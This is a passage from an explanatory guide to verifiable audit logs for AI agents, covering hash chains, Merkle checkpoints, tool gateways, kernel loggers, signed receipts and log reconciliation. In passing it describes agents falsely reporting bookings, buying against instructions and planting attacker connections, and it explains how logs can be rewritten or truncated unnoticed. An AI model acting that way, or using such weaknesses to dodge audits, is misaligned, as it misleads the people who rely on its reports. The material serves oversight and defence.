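Each entry needs a link to an inventory row. In Sharif's draft, every session should start with an entry that contains a hash of the agent's configuration and a list of its tools. The auditor can look up that hash in the inventory, and if no row matches, the agent was running in an undocumented configuration. Bindschaedler and colleagues put hashes of the agent's program, tools and add-on packages in each event, which would also reveal a change in the middle of a session.

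An inventory that people fill in by hand will miss any agent they forget or hide. The wholesaler can look for missing agents by comparing the inventory with the access keys on its account at the developer and with the gateway's log of connections to model providers. Software can also build the inventory from administrators' logs, but those may have gaps too. Knowles (2026), in *Uncovering agent logging gaps in Copilot Studio*, found that from at least 29 August to 25 September 2025, Microsoft's tool for building agents failed to log certain administrative actions concerning how customers shared, authenticated, logged and published their agents. An inventory built from that log could have missed a newly published agent.

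### Chaining entries together

The wholesaler then has to protect the entries from later changes. A hash chain does this by including each entry's hash in the next entry. The table shows a chain of three entries for the Bristol booking. Its four-character hashes are invented, and real ones are usually 64 characters long.

| Entry | Text | Hash of the previous entry | Hash of this entry |
|---|---|---|---|
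| 1 | 10:02:05. Sent request: order 4471, Bristol, 18 kg | None | a41f |
| 2 | 10:02:06. Courier replied: booked, C-9053 | a41f | 7d20 |
| 3 | 10:02:08. Told clerk: booked for tomorrow | 7d20 | c958 |

The logging software computes the hash of entry 1, a41f, from the entry's text. It then writes a41f into entry 2 and computes that entry's hash, 7d20, from the text and a41f together. It writes 7d20 into entry 3 in the same way, so the last hash, c958, depends on every word in the log.

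Suppose someone wants to hide a mistake about the parcel's weight and changes 18 kg to 8 kg in entry 1. The hash of entry 1 becomes e603, but entry 2 still contains a41f. An auditor who recomputes the hashes will find that entry 1's hash doesn't match the one stored in entry 2.

The editor can repair the break by writing e603 into entry 2, but this changes the hash of entry 2, so entry 3 must be corrected too. After both repairs, the chain is consistent again and ends in 52d7. Only someone who remembers that it used to end in c958 will notice the change. At the speeds in Sharif's draft, a computer could rebuild even a chain of a million unsigned entries in under two minutes. If the entries carry digital signatures, the editor also needs the signing key, which the operator of the harness may well have.

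Someone can delete entries from the end of a hash-chained log without recomputing any hashes, because no later entry contains the hashes of the deleted ones. Sharif's draft recommends ending each session with an entry that gives the number of records and a hash covering the session. If that entry is missing, the session either crashed or lost its last entries.

Sharif's tombstone records have hashes of their own, so they break the chain too. The checking software accepts the break if the tombstone holds the original entry's hash. That's a sensible compromise, but anyone who can write a tombstone can remove an embarrassing entry and still pass the check. An auditor should therefore ask who approved each erasure and compare the erasures with the actual requests.

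### Merkle trees and checkpoints

To check one entry against the final hash of a chain, the auditor needs every entry after it. A Merkle tree makes this check much quicker. The software hashes each entry, joins the hashes in pairs and hashes each pair. It repeats the pairing and hashing until it has a single value, the root, which depends on all the entries.

In a tree with four entries, someone can prove that entry 3 is present by supplying the hash of entry 4 and the combined hash of entries 1 and 2. The verifier hashes entry 3, combines that hash with the hash of entry 4, and combines the result with the hash of entries 1 and 2. If the final hash equals the root, entry 3 was in the log when the software computed the root.

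The proof grows slowly with the number of entries because each level of the tree has half as many values as the level below it. A million entries need 20 levels, since 20 doublings give 1,048,576. The proof has one 32-byte hash per level, so it takes up about 640 bytes. The wholesaler could show the courier the Bristol entry with its proof, and the courier could check it without seeing the other 999,999 entries. The wholesaler could not produce such a proof for a booking that the harness never logged.

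All of this depends on the verifier having the right root or, for a chain, the right final hash. The wholesaler can arrange that with checkpoints, where its software sends the current value at a fixed interval to another party, such as the courier or an outside auditor. The recipient needs to store only 32 bytes and learns nothing about the customers. If someone at the wholesaler rewrites the September log in December, the log's recomputed value will no longer match the one the auditor received in September.

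A checkpoint protects only the entries before it, so hourly checkpoints leave up to an hour of entries that someone could still rewrite. It also has to go to someone outside the control of the people who might alter the log. (An operator might send different checkpoints to different readers, which calls for independent witnesses.)

Sharif also recommends keeping two full copies of the log, one in a searchable database and one in storage that accepts new entries but doesn't allow changes. A compliance team or an outside firm would run the unchangeable copy, and the two parties would compare copies every hour or day. This costs more than a checkpoint, which only reveals that something changed, but it lets them restore an altered entry. Storage shouldn't be a serious obstacle, since by Sharif's estimate an agent that writes 10,000 entries a day needs at most about 7 GB a year, although the full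 text of prompts and replies would add to that.

### Trusted timestamps

How well a checkpoint shows the order of events depends on how well its recipient remembers when it arrived. A timestamping authority provides firmer evidence. Under the RFC 3161 standard, the wholesaler sends the authority a hash, and the authority returns a signed token containing the hash and the time. The token proves that the data existed by then, but not that the event took place at that time or that the log's own times are correct.

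Timestamps are most useful against entries that someone invents later. If the wholesaler produces an approval dated 7 September but the earliest token covering it is from December, the auditor has good reason to doubt the date. A token from the morning of 7 September would rule out that kind of backdating. The token could also support the claim that the harness logged a booking before making it, if its time is earlier than the time in the courier's log.

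Sharif says each request to an authority takes 50 to 200 milliseconds and recommends batching requests. One token for an hourly checkpoint covers every entry before that checkpoint, but it can't show whether the harness wrote a particular entry one second before the booking or one second after.

### Agent Flight Recorder

Agent Flight Recorder combines most of these methods. It intercepts each tool call, writes an event with the eight kinds of detail, and adds the event to a hash chain. By default, after every 100 events, it builds a Merkle tree and combines the tree's root with the result from the previous batch. It then publishes the combined value on a blockchain, a public database that many independent computers maintain, so no single party can easily rewrite it. Outsiders can see the published values but not the events behind them.

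The recorder encrypts the full text of each event with a separate key. An auditor who is investigating three events out of a thousand can receive only the keys for those three and can't read the others. The protection is weaker in a lawsuit, because anyone who obtains the key for a whole batch can read every event in it. The wholesaler also has to keep the encrypted texts safe, since the blockchain can't replace them if they are lost.

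Bindschaedler and colleagues measured recording time and storage use with simulated workloads of up to 10,000 events on a single computer. A typical event took about 48 microseconds to record, compared with 20 for an ordinary text log, and needed 512 bytes of storage instead of 272. Preparing each value for the blockchain took about 30 milliseconds, although a live system could do that in the background. Neither delay would matter next to a request that takes a second to reach a courier. A replay of 38 real events from SWE-agent showed the same pattern.

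Publishing was also cheap, but the price depended heavily on the blockchain. The researchers estimated that publishing 100,000 events in batches of 100 would cost $2.30 on a low-cost network built on top of Ethereum and $6,885 on Ethereum itself, based on computation measured on a test network and assumed prices. An agent that performs one action per second would fill a batch in under two minutes. If the wholesaler's agent produced 1,000 events over a ten-hour day, a batch would take about an hour to fill, and until then someone could still rewrite its entries. A less active agent should therefore publish at fixed times instead of waiting for a full batch.

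The researchers also tampered with the simulated log at ten positions. The table shows how many of the ten changes each setup caught.

| Change | Hash chain only | With Merkle batches | With published values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edit an entry | 9 | 10 | 10 |
| Delete an entry | 9 | 10 | 10 |
| Reorder entries | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Present a different version of the log | 0 | 0 | 10 |

The chain missed edits and deletions at the last position, as the three-entry example suggests. The perfect scores mainly confirm that the software works as expected from the mathematics. In the tests of a chain alone, the edits left later entries unchanged, so the scores don't cover an intruder who repairs the whole chain.

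The blockchain helps most when the parties have no outsider they both trust. Bindschaedler and colleagues accept that a chain and unchangeable storage are enough for a company's internal audits, and that two firms with an agreed auditor may do better with timestamps or a shared append-only log. The wholesaler and the courier already have a contract, so they can name someone to hold the checkpoints and probably don't need a blockchain. The study didn't test these alternatives.

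### Intact logs with missing entries

None of these seals can show that the entries were true when they were written, as Dai and colleagues found with their hash chain, or that the log is complete. Bindschaedler and colleagues explicitly exclude completeness from their goals, because an action that bypasses the recorder leaves no event to seal. Once an intruder controls the computer, its new entries can't be trusted, even though their hashes are correct.

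Microsoft 365 Copilot, the AI assistant in Microsoft's office software, had a fault of this kind in 2025. When Copilot reads a file to answer a question, the customer's audit log is supposed to show which file it used. On 4 July 2025, an employee of the security company Pistachio noticed that the log sometimes did not show which file Copilot had used. According to Pistachio's *Copilot Broke Your Audit Log, but Microsoft Won’t Tell You*, this could happen by accident, or a user could cause it deliberately.

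The accounts differ on what the log contained. Pistachio describes the log as empty, heise online's *AI assistant* describes an empty entry, and Tony Redmond's *Microsoft Fixes Copilot Audit Records* (2025) refers to missing file data. Most likely, the log recorded the conversation with Copilot but left out the file. In any of these cases, an investigator who searched for everyone who had opened a confidential document would have missed some of them. Microsoft's log doesn't add an ordinary file-access entry when Copilot reads a file, so no other entry in that log would have shown the access.

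Microsoft told Pistachio that it would complete the fix on 17 August 2025, and Redmond reported on 22 August that the records included the file details again. Pistachio says that another researcher had disclosed the problem a year earlier and that Microsoft said it had no plans to tell customers. The OECD's *Microsoft Copilot Flaw Enables Undetectable Access to Sensitive Files* (2025) lists the fault as an AI incident but identifies no specific harm. Customers investigating events from before the fix still can't treat a file's absence from the log as evidence that nobody used Copilot to read it.

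A hash chain over Microsoft's log would have passed every check, because the information was missing before the entries could have been sealed. Pistachio found the fault because it was deliberately triggering log entries to test one of its own products. Other customers can run the same kind of test by having the agent perform a few known actions every week and after each software update, then checking that every action appears in the log with all its fields.

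## Getting a second record from a party that did not take the action

Planned test actions can reveal a fault that affects every entry of one kind, but they can't show whether the harness left out a particular booking last week. For that, the wholesaler needs a record from another source. To check a claim that an agent logs every external action, Zhao asks for a record that the agent doesn't write and that every relevant action has to reach. Few sources meet both conditions. The courier's log covers only its own bookings. A gateway can cover every courier, but it usually belongs to the firm whose agent is being checked.

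### Gateways in front of the tools

A tool gateway handles the tool calls themselves, whereas the wholesaler's network gateway may log only connections. The harness sends each call to the gateway, which passes it to the right service and returns the reply, so the gateway can log both the arguments and the result. Many of these gateways use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a widely adopted standard for connecting agents to tools. According to *MCP-38* (2026), a catalogue of threats to systems that use MCP, the protocol provides no audit trail by default, so somebody has to add the logging.

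One gateway can serve all of a firm's agents. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends that the gateway also assign the trace identifiers, so that investigators can connect the logs of several agents without anyone changing the agents' code.

Writing the entries takes very little time. The gateway in *Governed MCP* (2026), which runs in the operating system's kernel, adds each decision to a hash chain in about 0.73 microseconds. *Prompts Don't Protect* (2026) measured a gateway that checks an agent's permissions before listing its tools, and the delay was negligible compared with the 0.5 to 30 seconds a model typically takes to respond. That test ran on one local machine, so it left out most of the network delays of a real deployment.

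Installing a gateway can change how the agent behaves, though. *GatewayBench* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared seven gateways, some of which gave the model a full list of tools at the start, while others let it search for them. The researchers then added up to 1,500 irrelevant tools. With full lists, the agents completed slightly fewer tasks as the number of tools grew, and the amount of text the model had to process rose steadily. With search, both stayed roughly level. A wholesaler with two tools would notice little of this, but a firm that installs a gateway for its logs should test its agents again afterwards and add the gateway's version to its inventory.

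A gateway's log is complete only if the agent can't act except through the gateway. *Epistemic Guard* (Maxwell, 2026) describes a small gateway that starts each tool server itself, so that the agent can reach the server only through the gateway. The gateway distinguishes four outcomes: the call succeeded, the tool reported an error, the server rejected the call before running it, or the server crashed partway through. In a test with ten calls of each kind, it classified all 40 correctly. An investigator can use the records of crashed calls to see which bookings to check with the courier. But Maxwell warns that the gateway misses anything the agent does through shell commands or a built-in web tool. It also can't detect when a server falsely reports success.

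### The server that grants permissions

An authorization server provides a more useful second record when its grants are narrower than the manager's blanket approval of bookings up to £50. In Zhao's teaching case, the firm's policy requires each grant to specify an email's recipient and the hash of its attachment, and a signed-in person must approve the grant before the agent sends anything.

For one email in that case, the server logs the user's approval at 10:02:11. The mail gateway logs the delivery at 10:02:15, to the same recipient, with a matching hash that it computed from the attachment itself. The agent's log refers to the same approval. An auditor can therefore confirm that this email met the policy without relying on the agent's account alone.

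An equivalent grant for the Bristol booking would name the order, the address and the weight. The main drawback is that the manager has to spend time approving these details before each booking. Zhao's example policy reduces the work a little by letting one grant cover several documents for the same recipient. The firm also has to request the details explicitly, because the draft standard behind the example lists seven minimum fields for an audit entry, and the recipient isn't among them.

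Even a narrow grant doesn't show that the agent used it. Zhao suggests having the mail gateway check for a valid grant before it delivers an email. The wholesaler's tool gateway could do the same for bookings, which would both block and record any unapproved booking.

### Loggers on the machine

Deleting a file or starting a program on the dispatch server leaves no trace at a gateway or a courier. On Linux, the deployer can record such actions with eBPF, a technology that runs small, pre-checked programs inside the kernel. Any program must go through the kernel to open a file or make a connection, so the logger does not depend on the harness to report these actions. *AgentSight* (2025) uses eBPF to record kernel activity and to read the agent's exchanges with the model, which are encrypted on the network.

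Linking an action to the model reply that requested it is harder. According to *AgentLoupe* (Bao, Liu and colleagues, 2026), AgentSight looks for actions by the agent's own process or its descendants that happened soon after a reply and resemble what the reply requested. Suppose the dispatch agent adds a job to the server's scheduler that books a delivery every Monday. The scheduler starts the booking program, perhaps days after the agent has finished, so neither the timing nor the family of processes links the booking to the reply.

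Bao and colleagues label each exchange with the model. Any program the agent starts inherits the label, as does any file that program writes. If an unrelated program later opens the file, it also picks up the label, so the Monday booking would still be traceable to the exchange that created the job. The researchers tried this with an agent that installed an hourly job to open a connection to an attacker, and AgentLoupe traced the connection to the original request. It also traced a command in one session to an instruction that an earlier session had left in a file.

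They report only those two cases and haven't measured how often labels spread too far or get lost. AgentLoupe slowed three coding tasks by 4.5% to 8.0%, compared with 1.7% to 4.5% for AgentSight. *Agent-Warden* (Cui, Gu and colleagues, 2026) tested a logger whose overhead was 0.2% to 3.5%, but it records only processes and ordinary files. It would show that the agent ran a script, but not the prompt behind the script or the connection to the courier.

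A kernel-level logger is only as reliable as the kernel, and Cui and colleagues assume that the attacker has not gained control of the kernel. An agent with full administrator rights could gain that control, so the deployer should withhold those rights and send the log to another machine as it is written. A logger that reads the agent's exchanges with the model creates the same privacy problems as a full harness log.

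### Which record to choose

The remaining candidates for a second record are the developer's stored copy of the model calls and the log of the service that receives the action. Both often exist already, so the deployer mainly has to get access to them and make sure nobody deletes them too soon.

| Second writer | What it records | What it misses | Who controls it | Main cost | Choose it when the risk is |
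|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool gateway | Calls sent through it, with arguments and replies | Actions on the machine and traffic by other routes | Deployer or hosting company | Installation, and retesting the agents | A harness that drops entries, across many services |
| Permission server | Who approved what, when and within which limits | Whether the agent used the permission | Deployer's identity team | Staff time for approvals | Actions that nobody authorised |
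| Machine logger | Programs and files; sometimes connections and model traffic | Events on other machines | Deployer or hosting company | Up to 8% slower in the tests above, and a large volume of entries | An agent that can run commands or change files |
| Developer's copy | Text sent to the model, and its replies | Whether the harness carried out a requested call | Developer | Storage of sensitive text, and a contract for access | Missing or altered model replies |
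| Receiving service | What arrived, and how the service responded | The user's instruction, and actions at other services | Outside service | An export or receipts, which the service may refuse | A dishonest operator, or an action that moves money, goods or data |

The wholesaler would probably do best with the courier's bookings and the authorization server's grants, because the main dangers are a parcel nobody ordered and a price nobody approved. It would also need a machine logger if the agent could run shell commands. A firm whose agent uses dozens of services, most of which won't share their logs, would have to rely more on a gateway.

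The choice also depends on who needs convincing. A gateway log can satisfy the wholesaler's own managers that the harness works properly. It shouldn't satisfy a customer who suspects the wholesaler, since the same administrator may be able to edit both logs. Keita and Homan (2026) make a similar argument about research in *Computer Science Conferences Should Require Nonrepudiable Experimental Results*, where they propose that a separate service with no stake in a paper's acceptance hold the key that signs a record of each experiment. Their software also registers failed and interrupted runs, so an author can't report only the best one, but it has no record of runs made without it. Similarly, a customer wouldn't know to check the records of a courier the wholesaler never mentioned.

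### Receipts signed by the agent's own runtime

A party can provide a second record by handing over a whole log or by issuing a receipt, which is a signed statement about a single action. Who holds the signing key determines whose lies the receipt can expose.

In *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (Basu, 2026), the agent's runtime, the part of the harness that executes tool calls, signs a receipt after each call. The receipt contains the tool's name, hashes of the input and output, the number of results, some key facts from the output and the time. The model receives the output and the receipt's number but never the signing key. If the model tells the clerk that it booked a courier when no call took place, the runtime finds no receipt to support the statement. This check adds less than 15 milliseconds to a response, and it exposed most of the false statements in a synthetic test.

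The receipts wouldn't help the wholesaler against a dishonest hosting company. The company runs the runtime and holds its key, so it could sign a receipt for a booking that never happened. Basu also uses an HMAC, a code created and checked with the same secret key, so anyone able to verify a receipt could forge one. Basu states that changing the number of results would invalidate the signature, but the paper's formula doesn't include that field. To detect such a change, a checker would have to count the results in the original output and compare the output with its hash.

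Receipts can also connect an agent's answer to its source. Suppose the agent tells the clerk that the courier's last collection is at four o'clock. Hu, Hu and colleagues built a system, described in *Actions with Receipts* (2026), in which a receipt would tie that exact sentence to the passage it cites, the version of the document and the steps that led to the answer. Checking a receipt took 0.47 milliseconds. But Hu and colleagues assume that the software running the agent and recording its observations is honest, so the operator could also invent the underlying record in this design.

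Receipts from the operator's side do record some events that no outside service can. *Autonomous Action Runtime Management (AARM)* (2026), a proposed specification for controlling agents, requires a receipt for actions the system denied or postponed as well as those it allowed. Each receipt includes the policy applied, the reason and any approver. If the harness blocks a £300 shipment, the courier never learns of it, so only the wholesaler's side can record the refusal.

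### Receipts signed by both sides

With a two-sided receipt, the agent's side signs the request and the service signs its response. The wholesaler couldn't later deny asking for an 18 kg delivery, and the courier couldn't deny accepting it. Either party could still lie in its own part of the receipt, but it couldn't forge the other's signature.

Signet, an open-source project for MCP tools, has let the tool server sign a receipt for each response with its own key since version 0.4, according to Figuera. People edit the file of trusted keys by hand, and Signet doesn't publish receipts in a public log. If the hosting company stores the only copies of the receipts, it can delete the inconvenient ones, even though they carry both signatures.

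Figuera's comparison of Signet with other systems is slightly confusing because the text describes tool servers signing with their own keys, but the comparison table doesn't credit Signet with signing by the receiver or explain why. In the other six systems in the table, the signature comes from the agent, its platform or whoever operates a gateway in front of the tools.

### Sello, with receipts from the receiving service

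Figuera's own protocol, Sello, drops the agent's signature and relies entirely on the service's. It also gives the agent's owner a way to find the receipts without asking the operator. Suppose the wholesaler owns the dispatch agent and pays a hosting company to run it. The Bristol booking would produce a receipt in six steps:

1. The wholesaler creates a pair of encryption keys. Anyone can encrypt a message with the public key, but only the private key can decrypt it. The authorization server puts the public key in the agent's access token and signs the token. If the hosting company replaced the key with its own, the signature would no longer match.
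2. The agent presents the token to the courier. The courier checks the signature and then makes or refuses the booking.
3. The courier writes the receipt, which contains an identifier for the agent, the type of action, hashes of the request and reply, the result and the time.
4. The courier encrypts the receipt with the wholesaler's public key and signs the encrypted package with its own key.
5. The courier sends the package to a transparency log, an append-only log built as a Merkle tree. Independent witnesses countersign the log's root, which makes it hard for the log's operator to rewrite old entries unnoticed. The log returns a proof that it contains the package.
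6. The wholesaler computes the hash of the access token and asks the log for every package labelled with that hash. It checks each proof and the courier's signature, then decrypts the receipts.

The hosting company can't forge the courier's signature or remove the package from the transparency log. It also can't read the receipts, because the wholesaler keeps the private key. If the wholesaler loses that key, nobody can read its past receipts again.

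The design also limits the harm from a stolen signing key. A thief could backdate a receipt to before the theft, so Sello uses the time the log added the receipt, which the thief doesn't control. It rejects receipts added after the courier cancelled the key, but those added earlier still verify, including any from the thief.

A receipt contains hashes instead of the address and the weight. If the harness lost its entry for the booking, the receipt would show that the courier had accepted a request, but the wholesaler would have to ask the courier what was in it. The format allows extra fields, so the courier could add its reference, C-9053, and the price. Without those fields, Sello is better for detecting missing entries than for replacing the courier's log.

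Finding every receipt is also difficult. The wholesaler can verify that the log contains a particular receipt, but Sello provides no proof that a search returned all the matching ones. Rekor, the public log that Sello uses as its reference, may not support searches by token hash without extra software. The wholesaler could download the whole log and search it, or ask services to publish in several logs. Even a careful search can't find actions that the agent took without calling a participating service, or expose a service that conspires with the operator to issue false receipts.

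Publication also reduces privacy. The label on each package shows which service signed it and which token the agent used. Outsiders could count how often the courier deals with agents that use Sello, and anyone with a copy of the token, including the hosting company, could find all the packages linked to it.

### What a Sello receipt costs

A signed receipt is 467 bytes, whatever the size of the request. Figuera measured a median of about 0.45 milliseconds to create one and 0.28 milliseconds to verify it. An owner could check 100,000 receipts in roughly 32 seconds of processor time. Signing receipts would be trivial for the courier at a few bookings a minute, but a service that handles 1,000 calls a second would use nearly half of one processor core to sign them.

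Figuera, an independent researcher, designed the protocol, wrote the software and ran the tests alone. The tests ran on an Apple laptop that was also doing other work, so a dedicated server might be faster. More importantly, they used a mock log inside the same program, so the results exclude the time needed to send a receipt over the network and wait for a real log to add it. The figures show that the cryptography is fast, but not what it would require to run the whole system, including its witnesses, key registry and storage.

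The courier could avoid most of the delay by confirming the booking at once and publishing the receipt in the background. But if its software crashed before publishing it, the wholesaler would have a booking without a receipt. A practical version would need a queue that survives a crash, and an agreed time after which a missing receipt counts as a fault.

### Why services don't issue them yet

Figuera says that no services have adopted Sello in 2026. The courier would bear the cost of signing and publishing, while the wholesaler would get most of the benefit. The courier would also create evidence that others could use against it in a dispute.

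Figuera suggests three ways this could change. A regulator could require receipts, perhaps as a way to meet the logging duties in the EU AI Act. Payment systems could settle an agent's purchase only if the seller issued a receipt. Or buyers could come to prefer, and pay more for, services that provide receipts.

Withholding payment until the seller issues a receipt looks the most promising, because it gives the seller an immediate reason to comply. The AI Act's logging duties don't cover a courier that only receives a booking, so a new rule would have to cover the courier directly or require deployers to use only services that issue receipts. A price premium for receipts will probably take longer, because customers first have to understand what a receipt proves.

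The wholesaler doesn't have to wait for any of this. It can use its contract with the courier to get a daily file of all bookings on its account. The file wouldn't have the cryptographic protection of a Sello receipt, but it would include the addresses and prices. Receipts are more valuable when an agent deals with many sellers that have no contract with its owner, as a shopping agent does.

### One purchase under three labels

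*Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* (Luitel, 2026) gives the example of a person who tells an agent to find a shirt for less than $30 but not to buy it. The agent places an order anyway. Here is how the three companies involved might record the order, with invented names and numbers.

| Company | How it labels the buyer | How it labels the agent | What its record shows |
|---|---|---|---|
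| AI provider | User 20881 | Shopping agent, session 7f3 | An instruction to find a shirt and not buy it |
| Retailer | J. Reed's store account | The AI provider's app | Order 60417, one shirt, $27 |
| Payment service | Customer 5590 | None | A $27 charge from the retailer |

An investigator may struggle to match entries from different records even when every entry is accurate. The retailer records which AI provider's software placed the order but not which agent, and the payment service uses a different label for the same customer. The investigator would have to match the entries by price and time, as with a courier that hadn't stored the harness's identifier.

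Matching the entries doesn't show whether the person authorised the purchase. The agent's access token allowed it to check out, but the person may have approved that token weeks earlier. The instruction not to buy stayed with the AI provider, so the retailer had no reason to refuse the order.

Luitel proposes a short-lived task reference that all three companies would store, much like the correlation identifier in the courier example. The AI provider would turn the person's request into specific limits, such as "search for 15 minutes, no purchase", and ask the person to approve them. The provider would sign a record linking the limits to the account, the agent and the task reference. If the agent tried to buy something, the retailer would check the order against that record and refuse the order because the limits rule out a purchase. An investigator could also compare the limits with the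 person's original words to see whether the provider had translated the request wrongly.

Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) already does part of this. It records the limits a user approved and the information each participant received, and the parties can use these records in a dispute. It doesn't specify who pays for the unwanted shirt. It also doesn't specify how long each company must keep its records or how anyone can retrieve them, so a buyer who challenges a charge after several months may find that one of the three records is gone.

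American rules don't yet close these gaps. The AI AGENT Act, a bill Senator Mark Warner introduced in July 2026, would generally require agents acting for users to keep real-time records of their actions. It would also direct NIST to identify or develop standards for proving that a user delegated authority to an agent. According to Luitel, the bill doesn't expressly require records that link the user's instruction to the retailer's order and the payment. NIST's draft plan from February 2026 starts with agents that work inside a single organisation and leaves agents from untrusted outside sources for later.

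## Comparing two sets of records

Once the wholesaler has a second record, it can reconcile the two by matching them entry by entry, in both directions, and explaining any entries left unmatched. Bookkeepers do the same when they check a company's cash book against its bank statement.

Suppose the wholesaler has put a tool gateway in front of its dispatch agent and wants to check the records for September. The harness's log has 10,000 entries for the month and the gateway's has 10,015. The difference of 15 is a poor measure of how many calls appear in only one log, because entries missing from one log offset entries missing from the other. If each log lacked a different 500 calls, the totals would be identical.

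### Fixing the period and the scope

The wholesaler should decide what to compare before anyone looks at the logs, because people may be tempted to rule an awkward entry out of scope once they've seen it. Here the period is 1 to 30 September, British Summer Time, and the scope is every tool call the dispatch agent makes to an outside service. File deletions on the dispatch server are out of scope because the gateway can't record them. If the comparison included actions that only one log is supposed to record, every one of them would show up as unmatched even when nothing was wrong.

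Whoever does the comparison should get each log directly from the system that wrote it, check its seals and set aside an untouched copy. It helps to request an extra hour of records before and after the month, because a call that the harness sent one second before midnight on 30 September may appear in the gateway's log on 1 October and would otherwise look missing.

Both loggers also need to have run throughout. A night without entries may mean the agent had nothing to do or a logger was down, and the server's restart records should show which. *DFAH-Bench* (Khatchadourian, 2026) makes the same distinction for financial agents. An empty record can mean the agent used no tools, but a missing or damaged record can't show that.

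### Normalising and matching

Next, software converts copies of both logs to the same field names, time zone and units, so that "18" and "18.0" no longer count as different weights. It shouldn't remove duplicates at this stage, because two identical entries may be two real bookings. It also shouldn't round or trim more than necessary. If it reduced addresses to cities, it would hide the fact that a parcel went to the wrong street in Bristol.

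Some differences remain because the two systems legitimately hold different versions of the same text. Dai and colleagues found this with cline, a coding harness that cut some long tool outputs to 8,000 characters before sending them to the model but kept the full text in its own record. A word-for-word comparison shows a mismatch, although neither copy is false.

The software then matches entries by correlation identifier. Each entry can belong to only one match, because otherwise a single call at the gateway could account for two bookings in the harness's log. The software can match entries that have lost their identifiers by address, weight and time, but the report should mark those matches as weaker.

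For September, 9,990 entries match by identifier. This shows only that both logs contain the call, so the software also compares the remaining fields of each pair. They agree in 9,988 pairs. In the other two, the harness logged a weight of 18 kg and the gateway recorded a request for 8 kg. These discrepancies need an explanation as much as missing entries do.

### Explaining the leftovers

Ten entries appear only in the harness's log, and 25 appear only in the gateway's. Someone has to sort all 35 by cause.

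| Found only in | Entries | Cause | Evidence for the cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harness's log | 5 | The harness refused a booking above the price limit and sent nothing | The refusal entries, and the limit in the inventory |
| Harness's log | 3 | The connection failed before the call reached the gateway | A network error, followed by a later attempt that matches |
| Harness's log | 1 | The call crossed midnight on 30 September | The gateway's entry for 1 October |
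| Harness's log | 1 | Unexplained: a booking logged as successful | None |
| Gateway | 11 | The harness logged several attempts as one entry | The same identifier, with attempt numbers |
| Gateway | 7 | The harness crashed on 14 September before saving its last entries | The server's restart record, and the courier's bookings |
| Gateway | 3 | The IT team tested the gateway | The team's own list of test calls |
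| Gateway | 1 | The call crossed midnight on 31 August | The harness's entry for 31 August |
| Gateway | 3 | Unexplained: calls to the booking tool | None |

That accounts for 31 of the 35 and leaves four unexplained. The fourth column matters most, because "probably a retry" is a guess until someone finds the original attempt. The evidence should also come from outside the entry itself.

An explained entry can still be a problem. The wholesaler's records are missing the seven bookings lost in the crash, so it should add them, marked as late additions, and fix the fault. The 11 retries may have produced duplicate deliveries at £14.60 each, so somebody should check them with the courier. The wholesaler should also track the number of entries in each category from month to month. If retries jumped from 11 to 200, either the network has a fault or someone is labelling awkward entries as retries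 to avoid investigating them.

In real logs, too, most leftover differences are harmless. When Dai and colleagues compared 365 unaltered records with an outside ledger, they found 326 differences, spread over 227 of the records. About three quarters were bookkeeping, such as shortened outputs and messages that the harness writes for itself. Another 14 were final entries that the harness hadn't saved when a run crashed or hit its time limit. In the other 61 cases, the harness had dropped something the model produced. A checker who treated every difference as suspicious would have investigated 227 records to find the 33 that could mislead a reader.

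### Escalating the rest

The four unexplained entries and the two pairs with different weights go to somebody who doesn't run the agent. That person should first stop any routine deletion that could affect the evidence, then request the full text of the calls and look for each one in a third record. The courier's log should show whether a booking followed each of the three unexplained calls at the gateway, and the authorization server's log should show whether a grant covered each call. The courier can say whether it received the booking found only in the harness's log.

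An unexplained entry is a reason to ask questions, not yet proof of wrongdoing. The report should list entries that stay unexplained as such, because a checker under pressure to close the month may otherwise put them in a category that nearly fits. Khatchadourian's suggested audit procedure, which nobody has tested in practice, also lets records remain unresolved.

### Checking only a sample

PCAOB's *AS 2315* defines audit sampling as applying a procedure to less than 100 percent of the items in a class. Software can match 10,000 entries in seconds, so the wholesaler has no reason to match only a sample. Sampling makes sense when a person has to make each check, for example because the courier supplies its bookings only as scanned delivery notes.

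Suppose the checker picks a share *q* of the delivery notes at random and looks for each booking in the harness's log, and *m* of the bookings are missing from that log. Any one missing booking escapes the check with probability 1 − *q*. All of them escape with probability (1 − *q*)^*m*, so the chance of finding at least one is

1 − (1 − *q*)^*m*.

With 5% checked and 20 unlogged bookings, that is 1 − 0.95^20, or 64%. The table gives the chance for some other values.

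| Unlogged actions | 5% checked | 20% checked | 50% checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 20% | 50% |
| 3 | 14% | 49% | 88% |
| 20 | 64% | 99% | Over 99.9% |
| 60 | 95% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |

Checking a small sample of the notes is a good way to catch a harness that drops entries regularly, but it will probably miss a single hidden shipment. To have a 95% chance of finding at least one of three unlogged bookings, the checker would have to examine 63% of the notes. But if the harness dropped three bookings every month, checking 5% of the notes each month would give an 84% chance of finding at least one within a year. The wholesaler could therefore check every expensive booking and sample the cheap ones.

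The formula depends on where the sample comes from. The AUASB, Australia's auditing standards board, requires auditors to consider the population they sample from and give every unit in it a chance of selection. A booking missing from the harness's own log can't be selected from that log, so the sample has to come from the courier's notes.

The checker also has to pick individual bookings rather than blocks of time. Suppose all 20 missing bookings fell within the hour of a crash. Picking a random 5% of the month's hours would give a 5% chance of finding any of them, while picking a random 5% of bookings would give a 64% chance. Nobody who could influence the harness's log should know in advance which bookings the checker will pick.

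### How the Hearsay study tested comparison

In the *Hearsay* preprint, Dai and colleagues tested two-way comparison on five real coding-agent harnesses: aider, cline, opencode, SWE-agent and mini-swe-agent. They used fourteen programming tasks, each with a fault to repair. Eight tasks recreated failures from production systems, and six came from SWE-bench Verified, a public collection of real software bugs. Each harness attempted every task twice with the same model, which gave 140 runs of at most seven minutes each. The researchers then repeated all 140 runs with a second vendor's model and did 84 more with a third vendor's model, using three of the harnesses.

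During each run, a proxy between the harness and the model copied every request and reply to a ledger outside the harness. A monitor on the machine added every program start and file change to the same ledger. The ledger was hash-chained, and a public service timestamped its latest entry.

The researchers had to build this ledger themselves because their audit of sixteen agent frameworks had found no record that an outsider could check. They also rated the integrity of each framework's session record. Fourteen were on the lowest level, meaning the software either keeps no durable record of a session or rewrites or deletes it in normal use. Aider and deepseek-harness were on the second level, with an append-only record from a single writer. No framework reached the third level, which requires a second writer whose record someone reconciles with the first.

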